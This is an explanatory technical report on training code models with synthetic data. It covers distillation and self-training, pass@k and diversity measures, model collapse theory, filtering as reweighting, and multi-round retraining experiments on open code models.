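# Training code models on the output of other AI models: quality, diversity and drift

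## Background: how code models learn from other models, and how the results are measured

A code model is a large language model that writes or changes computer programs. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and code and learns to predict each token (a word fragment or symbol) from the ones before it. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with programs, so that it does what a user asks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started with a general language model and trained it further on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It collected the files in May 2020, when people still wrote nearly all public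 code.

Developers now train code models partly on synthetic data, examples generated by a model or program rather than written by a person. Researchers look at three properties of the resulting models: quality (whether their programs work), diversity (how much their programs for the same task differ), and drift (how far their output moves from human code or from their own output before this training).

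### Two routes from model output to training data

Most synthetic data is made deliberately. Good human solutions are expensive to produce (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*), so developers prompt a model for programs, edits or bug fixes and train on the results. They know which model wrote each example and can discard examples they distrust.

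A code model can also learn from another model's output without anyone planning it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes how a programmer accepts code from an AI tool and saves it to a public repository, which a developer later collects to pretrain the next model. Such code has usually passed some check, such as compilation, tests or a colleague's review, though Song and colleagues note that AI systems now do part of the reviewing too. This route is much harder to study than deliberate training because the code is seldom labelled as AI-generated. Researchers must first work out which files a model wrote before they can make the comparison that is possible with purposely generated data, where one model is trained with the data and another without it.

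Deliberate generation can be further divided by whose output the model learns from. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger and more capable model. In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs. A teacher can pass on things the student did not know, including mistakes. Self-training has no such outside source, so any improvement has to come from the choice of problems, how the developers sample programs, or which programs they keep. The terms overlap in the literature. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune models on their own unchecked solutions and call this "self-distillation", while *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses both that term and "self-training" for the same family of methods. In this report, "self-training" covers both.

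A round is one cycle of generating data with the current model and training the next model on it. Over many rounds, this can lead to model collapse, in which models lose rare cases and then quality. Developers try to prevent this with a filter, a rule for choosing which generated examples enter the training set. An external filter, such as a compiler or a fixed test suite, does not depend on the model being trained, while a self-filter uses the model's scores of its own outputs.

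Song and colleagues express the difference between an external filter and a self-filter with a formula. If the model writes program c for task x with probability p(c|x), and the filter accepts that program with probability r(x,c), then the next model trains on programs in proportion to p(c|x) × r(x,c). An external filter keeps r fixed, but a self-filter's r changes whenever the model changes, so the filter's standard can decline along with the quality of the programs. If r becomes the same for everything the model writes, the filter no longer affects the mix of programs used for training.

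### Three kinds of synthetic edit

Much of programming is changing existing code. Version control systems store these changes as commits, each with a short message from the programmer. Researchers extract commit data from these systems, which consists of the versions of a file before and after a change. A diff shows the lines added and removed between two versions. The diffs below are invented examples, in which a plus marks an added line, a minus marks a removed line, and unmarked lines are unchanged.

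Commit data has known weaknesses. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) notes that commits show how often programmers save their work, not necessarily the steps in which they write it. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes commit data for uninformative messages and uneven quality. These weaknesses have led to interest in synthetic edits, which are changes to existing code that a model or a rule makes for use as training examples. The term covers three different things.

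A rule can cut a finished program into steps. LintSeq, the algorithm of Piterbarg and colleagues, works backwards: it deletes a random line, runs a linter (a tool that flags errors without running the code), deletes any further lines that the first deletion broke, and repeats until nothing remains. Played in reverse, the deletions become insertions that build up the program. The last step for a small function might be:

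```diff
 def mean(xs):
+    if not xs:
+        return 0.0
     return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Without the `if` line, the indented `return` beneath it would be an error, so the two lines are removed and reinserted together. The cutting doesn't use a model, but a model may have written the program. Piterbarg and colleagues started from about 88,900 pairs of instructions and programs that other models had generated. Their comparison of training on edits with training on whole programs therefore uses synthetic data on both sides. It tests the effect of the data's format and cannot show whether human code would have been better.

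Alternatively, a model writes the whole example. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose models bear the name NextCoder, gave a large model a snippet of real code as a seed and prompted it for a deliberately flawed program, then for a corrected version, then for instructions requesting the correction. The instruction might read "make this faster on long lists", and the change might be:

```diff
 def has_duplicate(xs):
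-    return any(xs.count(x) > 1 for x in xs)
+    return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)
```

The human-written snippet influences the subject, but the model generates the flaw, the fix and the request. A model also filtered the examples, grading each from 0 to 10 on five criteria and keeping those with an average of at least 7 and every grade above 5. This kind of filter does not depend on the student model, but it does not run the code, and it may well miss the kinds of mistakes that the generating model tends to make.

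The remaining kind belongs to next-edit prediction, in which an editor suggests a programmer's next change from the current code and recent edits. Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, an account by the company behind the Zed code editor, describes the method: the developers record a real editing state, a teacher model guesses the next change, and the student learns to reproduce the guess. What the programmer in fact typed next plays no part in the training. Suppose someone has just renamed a parameter from `radius` to `r` in the top line. The teacher might propose:

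```diff
 def area(r):
-    return 3.14159 * radius ** 2
+    return 3.14159 * r ** 2
```

Here the surrounding code is real and often half-finished, there is no instruction, and only the change is synthetic. There is usually no single right answer, so Zed's developers compared the student's output with three teacher completions for each example.

A result for one of these formats may not hold for another, because errors arise at different points. Splitting a program into pieces introduces no new bugs. When a model writes both the faulty and the repaired version, it can get the repair wrong. A teacher model that predicts the next change can write correct code but misjudge what the programmer wanted.

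### Measuring quality

For whole programs, quality in this literature mostly means passing tests. Comparing the text of a program with a model solution works badly, since very different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that working and broken programs got overlapping scores on such a comparison. Researchers therefore run the code. Four sets of problems recur:

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
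- MBPP, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, introduced, has 974 short Python problems from crowdworkers with three tests each.
- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised HumanEval's average to 764, and *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) lists 105 per problem for 378 MBPP problems.
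- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates.

The extra tests change conclusions about which programs are correct and how models compare. Liu and colleagues show a program ChatGPT wrote to list the sorted common elements of two lists. It passed every original HumanEval test, even though its final step turned the sorted list into a set, which does not preserve order. Across 26 models, the stricter tests cut measured success by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed, and two open models moved ahead of ChatGPT.

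LiveCodeBench gives each problem's release date, so evaluators can avoid contamination (test problems appearing in the training data) by using only problems newer than the model's data. This protection expires as newer models are trained on later data. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested on problems from February to May 2025, which offer no safeguard for a model with later training data.

Edit suggestions seldom come with tests. Zed relies on the share of suggestions that users accept (the acceptance rate) and on a score for how similar the student model's text is to the teacher's. Neither measure shows directly that the resulting code works.

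### The pass@k estimator

Code models produce a different program on each attempt, so researchers draw several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests for a problem. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of programs, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-program selections that contain only failures. If fewer than k programs failed, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1. Researchers then average over problems.

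The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, where p̂ is the observed success rate, is biased. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws only two programs. Over many repetitions, the simpler formula averages 0.625, while the estimator above averages 0.75.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. Suppose each model writes 200 programs per problem. Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. More attempts don't help Model A, so its pass@5 is also 0.5. Model B has 100 correct programs out of 200 for each problem, so its pass@5 is 1 − C(100,5)/C(200,5), or about 0.97.

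A higher pass@k is compatible with greater diversity but is weak evidence for it. A model with a higher pass@k might still write the same correct program every time it succeeds. Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more reliable, and pass@5 can rise by more than pass@1 without any new kind of solution. For example, if the success rate on a problem rises from 0.1 to 0.2, pass@1 gains 10 percentage points and pass@5 gains about 26. Researchers nevertheless often read pass@k as a measure of diversity. Piterbarg and colleagues do so for their edit-trained models, and Zhang and colleagues do so when pass@5 rises by more than pass@1.

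Sampling settings also complicate the comparison. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Randomness alone does not guarantee a better score, though. In *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), the models with the most spread-out predictions did not have the best pass@k curves.

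### Measuring diversity directly

A cleaner approach measures how much the correct programs differ from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. If q₁, q₂, … are the shares of each solution among the correct answers, the measure is 1 minus the sum of their squares. It is 0 for a model with one solution and 0.5 for an even split between two, whatever the success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had near-perfect pass@8 on all five of the paper's task types but scored lower on this measure than much weaker models. On Python problems with several hundred valid outputs on average, about 500 attempts produced between one and four of them.

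That measure works only for tasks where a checker can tell solutions apart. For ordinary programs, researchers measure similarity instead. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) use JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores variable names and layout. JPlag gives a similarity of 1.00 to two of their sample programs that have the same structure but share fewer than half their words. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports similarities of 0.76 between C++ programs from one model and 0.55 between programs from different models, but cautions that structural variety may not reliably indicate deeper differences.

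Embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar programs close together, allow comparison on a larger scale. The Vendi score turns the similarities among n programs into an effective number of distinct ones, from 1 if all are identical to n if all are unrelated. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) used this score to compare 24 models with human contest entries. Human solutions scored 14.27 and the most diverse model 4.84, even though each model wrote 50 programs per problem and the typical human pool held 25. Pooling all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, which suggests that the gap is not just due to the human entries having many authors. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the embedding agrees only moderately with the AI judges used as the standard.

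### Measuring drift

Drift has to be measured against a reference, such as human code. Jangra and Muresan measured how closely model programs resemble two different human solutions to each problem, and found that models tend towards whichever approach more people had chosen (a correlation of about 0.7). So a model can lose diversity by repeating the most common human answer, even while its code still looks human.

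Researchers can compare a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the starting model. Aggarwal and colleagues restrict how many weights may differ from the original and test whether the model has kept its earlier abilities. Song and colleagues instead compare outputs across rounds. They convert programs to embeddings, find the directions in which these vary most, and calculate how much those directions overlap from one round to the next.

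Fine-tuning is meant to change a model, so a large distance from the original does not in itself mean damage. Changes are harder to judge when they affect habits that tests do not measure, such as how the model names variables or which libraries it prefers. These habits can change a lot while pass@1 stays the same.

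## Theory and text experiments: when repeated training on generated data loses information

A model trained on generated data learns from a finite sample of the previous model's possible output, and rare cases can be missing from that sample by chance. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that events which miss the sample "will never appear again". Suppose one program in a thousand uses a particular library, and a developer draws 1,000 programs from a model that has learned this share exactly. The chance that none of them uses the library is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model copies the proportions in its training data, it then gives the library a probability of zero, so the library can't appear in later samples either.

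The library's expected share stays at one in a thousand, because some samples contain two or three such programs. But a share that reaches zero cannot recover, so over many rounds one case after another disappears. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single case eventually fills the whole sample. Each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

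Common words last much longer than rare ones. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a word occurring m times in the original data survives t rounds of training with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/t). Over ten rounds, a word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. A word that occurs ten times has at least a 63% chance, and a word that occurs once is guaranteed only about a 10% chance. Suresh and colleagues checked this on simple models of Wikipedia text, drawing a million tokens per round. The bounds also held for sequences of several words, which the proof does not cover.

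### The Gaussian case

Continuous quantities, such as the length of a program, lose their spread in a similar way. Take a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ². Draw n values from it and refit the curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean x̄:

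s² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Squared distances from the true mean average σ² in expectation. Measuring from the sample's own mean lowers this average by σ²/n, because that mean is closer to the sample points. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n), and after t rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100 and t = 100, this leaves 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original variance. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because the average is raised by a few runs that keep much more.

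Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues use the unbiased version in their theorem and still find that the variance goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors shrinks toward zero in almost every run. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance.

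Suresh and colleagues show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. With a million values per round, 100 rounds remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. So for a developer who generates millions of programs, sampling noise should have little effect on common features over a few rounds, and the losses will be mainly among features that appear only a handful of times.

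### The *Nature* experiment

Real language models do more than copy proportions. They can give some probability to text absent from their training data, which makes a loss less permanent, but they also add errors. Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of error besides finite sampling. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

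Their main experiment, published in *Nature*, used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and fine-tuning on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They continued for nine rounds and repeated the whole experiment five times.

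With no original data after the start, the models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. The runs with original data also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

Later models wrote more passages to which the original model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. They also wrote some that the original model would almost never have produced, and finite sampling alone does not explain those. By the ninth round, a prompt about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be the cause, but when they penalized repetition, the models did even worse.

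Two design choices make the main result a poor guide to current practice. The first version of the experiment threw away all real data, which few developers would do. It also generated text with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. Beam search removes variety before any training takes place, and it made collapse much worse in later experiments.

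### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares discarding old data with keeping it. Its theory uses the linear regression framework from *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), in which y is a weighted sum of d inputs, with fixed true weights, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from n real examples, then generates n new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh noise. The next model trains on these new values.

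If each model trains only on the latest batch, the expected error of model number t (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t

If each model trains on everything so far, including the real examples, the error is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the earlier data dilutes each new batch. Batch i makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the estimate by only 1/i as much as it would if the batch were all of the data. Squaring that factor gives the 1/i² term in the sum.

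Keeping all the data also means training on more of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore added a third policy, in which the data is entirely synthetic but grows at the same rate. The table shows a worked example of the regression formulas with d = 10, n = 111 and σ² = 1, beside the researchers' results for a language model with 9 million parameters. The first model in each series was trained on the original data.

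| Training data for each new model | Regression error, 100th model (first model: 0.10) | Language-model loss, 4th model (first model: 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10.0 | 2.39 |
| Synthetic only, growing in size | 0.52 | 2.18 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 0.16 | 1.74 |

More synthetic data slows the damage, but in the regression model the error still grows without limit unless the real examples stay in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of up to about 126 million parameters, each trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. The slight improvement under accumulation is probably due in part to the extra training that came with the larger dataset.

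The π²/6 bound assumes that the true relationship and the model are both linear, that the inputs are independent of one another, and that each batch has at least d + 2 examples. It also assumes that the noise has the same variance in every round, that each round adds the same amount of data, and that nobody selects which synthetic examples to keep. *Context Collapse* (2026) relaxes one of these assumptions by allowing the inputs to change between rounds. It also shows that error diverges under replacement and stays controlled under accumulation with probability one, not just on average.

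A model's error can stay bounded while its output loses variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Accumulation also mixes real and synthetic data, and Yunzhen Feng, a researcher at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that doing this carelessly can mean needing much more data for similar performance.

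Developers also cannot let a training set grow forever. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) argue in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that the most realistic policy is to accumulate data and then train on a sample of fixed size. The benefit of accumulating data may be smaller under such a limit. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) limited the amount of data and found that adding text from older rounds to the human text and latest synthetic text made no significant difference.

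### New data from outside the loop

In the regression model, the only real data is the original batch. In practice people go on writing. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a loop in which every round adds both fresh real data and synthetic data, and each model trains on everything so far. Let α be the real share of each new batch. Let b describe how fast the method learns from purely real data, so that its error with n examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−b). Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor when b and α are equal, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as

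t^(−min(b, α))

The model therefore converges to the true distribution for any fixed real share above zero, though perhaps very slowly. When b = 0.5, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds if more than half of each batch is real, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as many if only a tenth is.

The proof does not depend on the type of model, but it assumes that the real examples are independent draws from the target distribution and that the synthetic ones are unfiltered. It also does not directly cover cross-entropy, the training objective of most language models. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. The variety of phrases fell almost to zero without real data, but with 10% real data it held up and perplexity kept improving. The real text was new in each round and totaled about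 five million tokens over the experiment, which is more favorable than keeping a tenth of an old dataset.

It follows that if the supposedly real data comes from a biased source, repeated training converges to that source instead of the intended target. Public repositories that already contain unlabelled AI output would be such a source for anyone trying to model human programming.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families in *Lost in Retraining*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. Exponential families are a broad class of distributions, including the Gaussian, that are fully determined by a short list of averages. When such a model is repeatedly refitted to its own samples by maximum likelihood, each average drifts at random, with no expected net change, until it reaches a boundary and stays there. Expected entropy, a measure of variety, falls faster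 in models with more parameters. A single data point from outside the loop can prevent this collapse, however many synthetic points accompany it. Regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values, can also work, but whether it does depends on the model.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, a press release about the work, emphasizes the single data point, but the theorem requires one in every round. Avoiding collapse also falls well short of staying accurate. In one of Jangjoo and colleagues' examples, the model estimates the average of a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts). If the true average is 4 and each round brings one outside point, their formula implies that the estimate keeps fluctuating around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and extra synthetic data does not narrow that range. Jangjoo and colleagues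 also acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the classical statistics they assume.

Researchers are still studying how much outside data is enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) considers a Gaussian refitted to accumulated data that isn't labelled as real or generated. It derives a sharp criterion for collapse and finds that a model can avoid collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

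Outside data can also come from another model. Vu and colleagues consider several developers who each start with some private data and then train on the pooled outputs of all their models. The models picked up concepts that were missing from their original data, but their performance on shared tasks also became more alike. Public code contains the output of many different models, so this setup is closer to how generated code accidentally enters training data than one in which a model trains only on its own output.

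### Filtering as reweighting

All the results so far assume that synthetic data goes into training unselected. Under the formula from Song and colleagues, a filter keeps programs in proportion to p(c|x) × r(x,c), the model's chance of writing a program times the filter's chance of accepting it. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate gives the exact distribution of accepted programs:

p(c | x, accepted) = p(c|x) × r(x,c) / Σ p(c′|x) × r(x,c′)

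where the sum runs over every program c′ the model might write. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, and the filter passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. Correct programs that pass make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of all output, and wrong ones that pass make up 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The accepted set is 36/54, or 67%, correct. If the filter passed both kinds at the same rate, the set would remain 40% correct however strict the filter was.

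Filtering multiplies the odds of correct to wrong by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 3 here. If each new model reproduced its training set perfectly and the filter stayed the same, repeated training would improve the model instead of degrading it, raising the correct share from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to errors that the filter doesn't remove. If 40% of programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass every test, and 50% fail, filtering raises the correct share to 80%. Further rounds leave it at 80% because the remaining wrong programs pass as often as the correct ones.

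It also applies to style. If there are two equally common ways of writing a correct program, and an AI judge accepts 90% of one and 60% of the other, the favoured style makes up 60% of the training set after one round and 88% after five. A filter that runs tests would accept both equally, so their proportions would change only through sampling noise. But no filter can restore a kind of program that the model has stopped writing, because a filter only selects from what the model writes.

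### Imperfect verifiers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good a filter has to be. In their theory a model learns to sort examples into two classes from synthetic labels, some of them wrong. If the filter accepts correct labels at rate φ and wrong ones at rate ψ, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

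With the pass rates from the earlier example, the limit is 75%. The condition holds exactly when more than half of the accepted labels are correct. As the amount of data grows without bound, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate below the limit and perfectly wrong above it.

This sharp jump does not carry over directly to writing programs. With two classes and unlimited data, a simple classifier can average out a minority of wrong labels. A model that imitates programs may learn to write the wrong ones too, and programs can be wrong in countless ways. Still, a filter can help even when it makes many mistakes, provided it favours correct examples strongly enough.

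Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model can filter its own output. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. Its single best guess was correct to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most likely was correct in only 19.2%. The model often failed to select a correct answer it had produced. Using a more capable model as the judge does not always help. In a news-summarization task, Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting training examples from Llama-2's output.

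Over many rounds, a verifier's own bias becomes the main problem. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, return to linear regression and give the verifier its own, slightly wrong, estimate of the true weights. The verifier accepts examples that are close enough to that estimate's predictions. This helps at first because it removes noisy examples, but eventually the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including its errors. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens, but the model still converges to the same estimate.

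Their image experiment shows that the early gains can be large. A model that had trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, while the same model retrained without a filter degraded badly. Yi and colleagues also describe earlier theory in which repeated selection by a fixed reward reduces diversity until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. The reweighting formula implies the same outcome, because repeated rounds compound even a slight bias in the filter toward some outputs.

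### Diversity and detection in text

Text experiments confirm that quality and diversity can change independently. Wang and colleagues summarize an experiment by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), who repeatedly added new real data and generated data to a language model's training set. The model's output became less diverse but remained largely coherent.

How developers sample the text makes a large difference. Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text for nine rounds, using only synthetic continuations after the start. They restarted from the same pretrained model each time, so the damage could come only from the data. Besides beam search, they tried pure sampling, which follows the model's probabilities exactly. They also tried three methods that favour likely tokens: a temperature of 0.9, top-k (sampling from the 50 most likely tokens)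 and nucleus sampling (sampling from the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability). Human text scores 89 on the diversity measure, which falls when a document repeats its own phrases.

| Sampling method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 17 → 11 | 13 → 89 | 7 → 3 |
| Pure sampling | 29 → 59 | 95 → 100 | 13 → 15 | 91 → 92 |
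| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 88 → 25 | 13 → 24 | 83 → 24 |
| Top-k | 29 → 48 | 85 → 70 | 13 → 19 | 83 → 57 |
| Nucleus | 29 → 49 | 92 → 87 | 13 → 22 | 87 → 47 |

Of the methods in the table, beam search, which the *Nature* experiment used, raised perplexity the most. Drayson and colleagues also tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and it ended slightly worse. With pure sampling, SmolLM2 barely deteriorated. GPT-2's text became more diverse under pure sampling, but only because it turned incoherent. Its score for resemblance to human writing fell from 90 to 7. A high diversity score is therefore worth little without some check on quality.

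A temperature below 1 narrows the output even without sampling noise, because it raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. If each new model learns a 60/40 choice perfectly, a temperature of 0.9 turns it into about 74/26 after nine rounds. At 0.2, the setting that Chen and colleagues found best for Codex's pass@1, a single round turns it into 88/12. The settings that give a user the most reliable single program may therefore be poor for generating training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar effect in their stories. Under replacement, the tenth model's loss was 2.91 with a temperature of 1 and 9.85 with a temperature of 0.3.

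Drayson and colleagues then tried to detect synthetic text before training on it. Their detector, itself a small language model, was 95% accurate on text like its training data and 86% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. They drew training examples at random, giving higher weight to those that looked human-written, rather than discarding suspicious documents. This is reweighting again, with the detector's score used in place of r.

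The method prevented collapse in all the mixed datasets tested. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, it even beat training on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful. Perplexity was usually only 1% to 7% lower than with unweighted training, although it was 26% lower for GPT-2 with pure sampling and equal amounts of both kinds of text. All these runs included a substantial amount of human text for the detector to identify.

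*SynthSentry* (2026) also deals with detection in unlabelled data. It argues for looking at rare material in particular, because earlier theory suggests that collapse removes the rare end of a distribution instead of thinning everything evenly. A detector that relies on average properties could miss this loss.

### Which assumptions hold for code

Finite sampling affects programs as much as prose. An uncommon language, library or algorithm can drop out of a generated dataset, and sampling at a low temperature makes this more likely. Using coding problems written by people offers some protection because it keeps the range of tasks fixed, but the range of solutions can still narrow. In the text experiments, every passage also began with human writing, and the generated continuations still deteriorated.

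The assumption that nobody selects the data is much less realistic for code. Feng and colleagues point out that compilers and other natural verifiers already do this selection in code generation. Compilers and fixed test suites are external to the model, so their standard does not decline with it. Under the reweighting formula, correctness can then rise over several rounds, whereas theory predicts a steady decline for unfiltered data. Many different programs can pass the same test suite, while the verifier in Yi and colleagues' regression model pulls everything towards a single estimate.

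This protection covers only what the tests check. A correct program passes whether its approach is common or rare, so the tests do not help preserve rare approaches. In theory, a code model's pass rate could therefore hold steady or improve while its programs become more alike.

The number of training rounds also matters. Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse requires several steps, each depending on the output of the last, and that using synthetic data once does not carry this danger. A developer who trains one student model on one teacher's programs is in that safer position. Training on public code is closer to a repeated loop, but public code mixes old and new human code with the output of several models. Drayson and colleagues caution that their findings may not generalize to code generation, where collapse could take a different form.

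## Experiments that retrain code models on their own programs for several rounds

To test whether code models collapse, Song and colleagues trained four open models on their own programs for five rounds. The models were SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, StarCoder2-3B and Code Llama-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. Each round started from the previous round's weights, so damage could add up.

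They compared five policies:

- No filter.
- Compilation, an external filter that keeps any program Python can compile.
- Fixed rules, an external filter that keeps programs of at least 50 tokens with little repetition.
- Perplexity, a self-filter. The model writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter it finds most predictable.
- Self-scoring, a self-filter. The model rates each of 20,000 programs by how much more probable it finds the label "good" than "bad", and keeps the top quarter.

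The table gives pass@1 before training and after round five.

| Model and benchmark | Before | No filter | Compilation | Fixed rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
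| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

Every model's score fell under every policy, usually by more than half. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 0.238 to zero when it was retrained on unfiltered programs.

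The scores are less precise than they look. Song and colleagues describe sampling 200 programs per problem, but their scores after training are all whole multiples of 1/164 on HumanEval+ and 1/378 on MBPP+, a pattern that one program per problem would produce. Qwen2.5-Coder's final HumanEval+ scores of 0.043, 0.098 and 0.122 then correspond to 7, 16 and 20 solved problems. For a model that solves about a tenth of 164 problems, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2.3 percentage points. The declines are far larger than that, but many of the gaps between filters are not. Each setting also had only one training run.

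### Valid programs and correct programs

In round five, 33.4% of the programs in Qwen2.5-Coder's unfiltered training set executed, against 89.8% with the compilation filter. The filtered model still lost about three quarters of its HumanEval+ score. Compilation checks only that the text follows the rules of the language. This invented example passes:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) + 1)
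```

The file also runs without an error, because Python does not execute a function's body until something calls the function. But the function returns the wrong answer for any list whose sum isn't zero. A compilation filter accepts both this version and the correct one, so the reweighting formula leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

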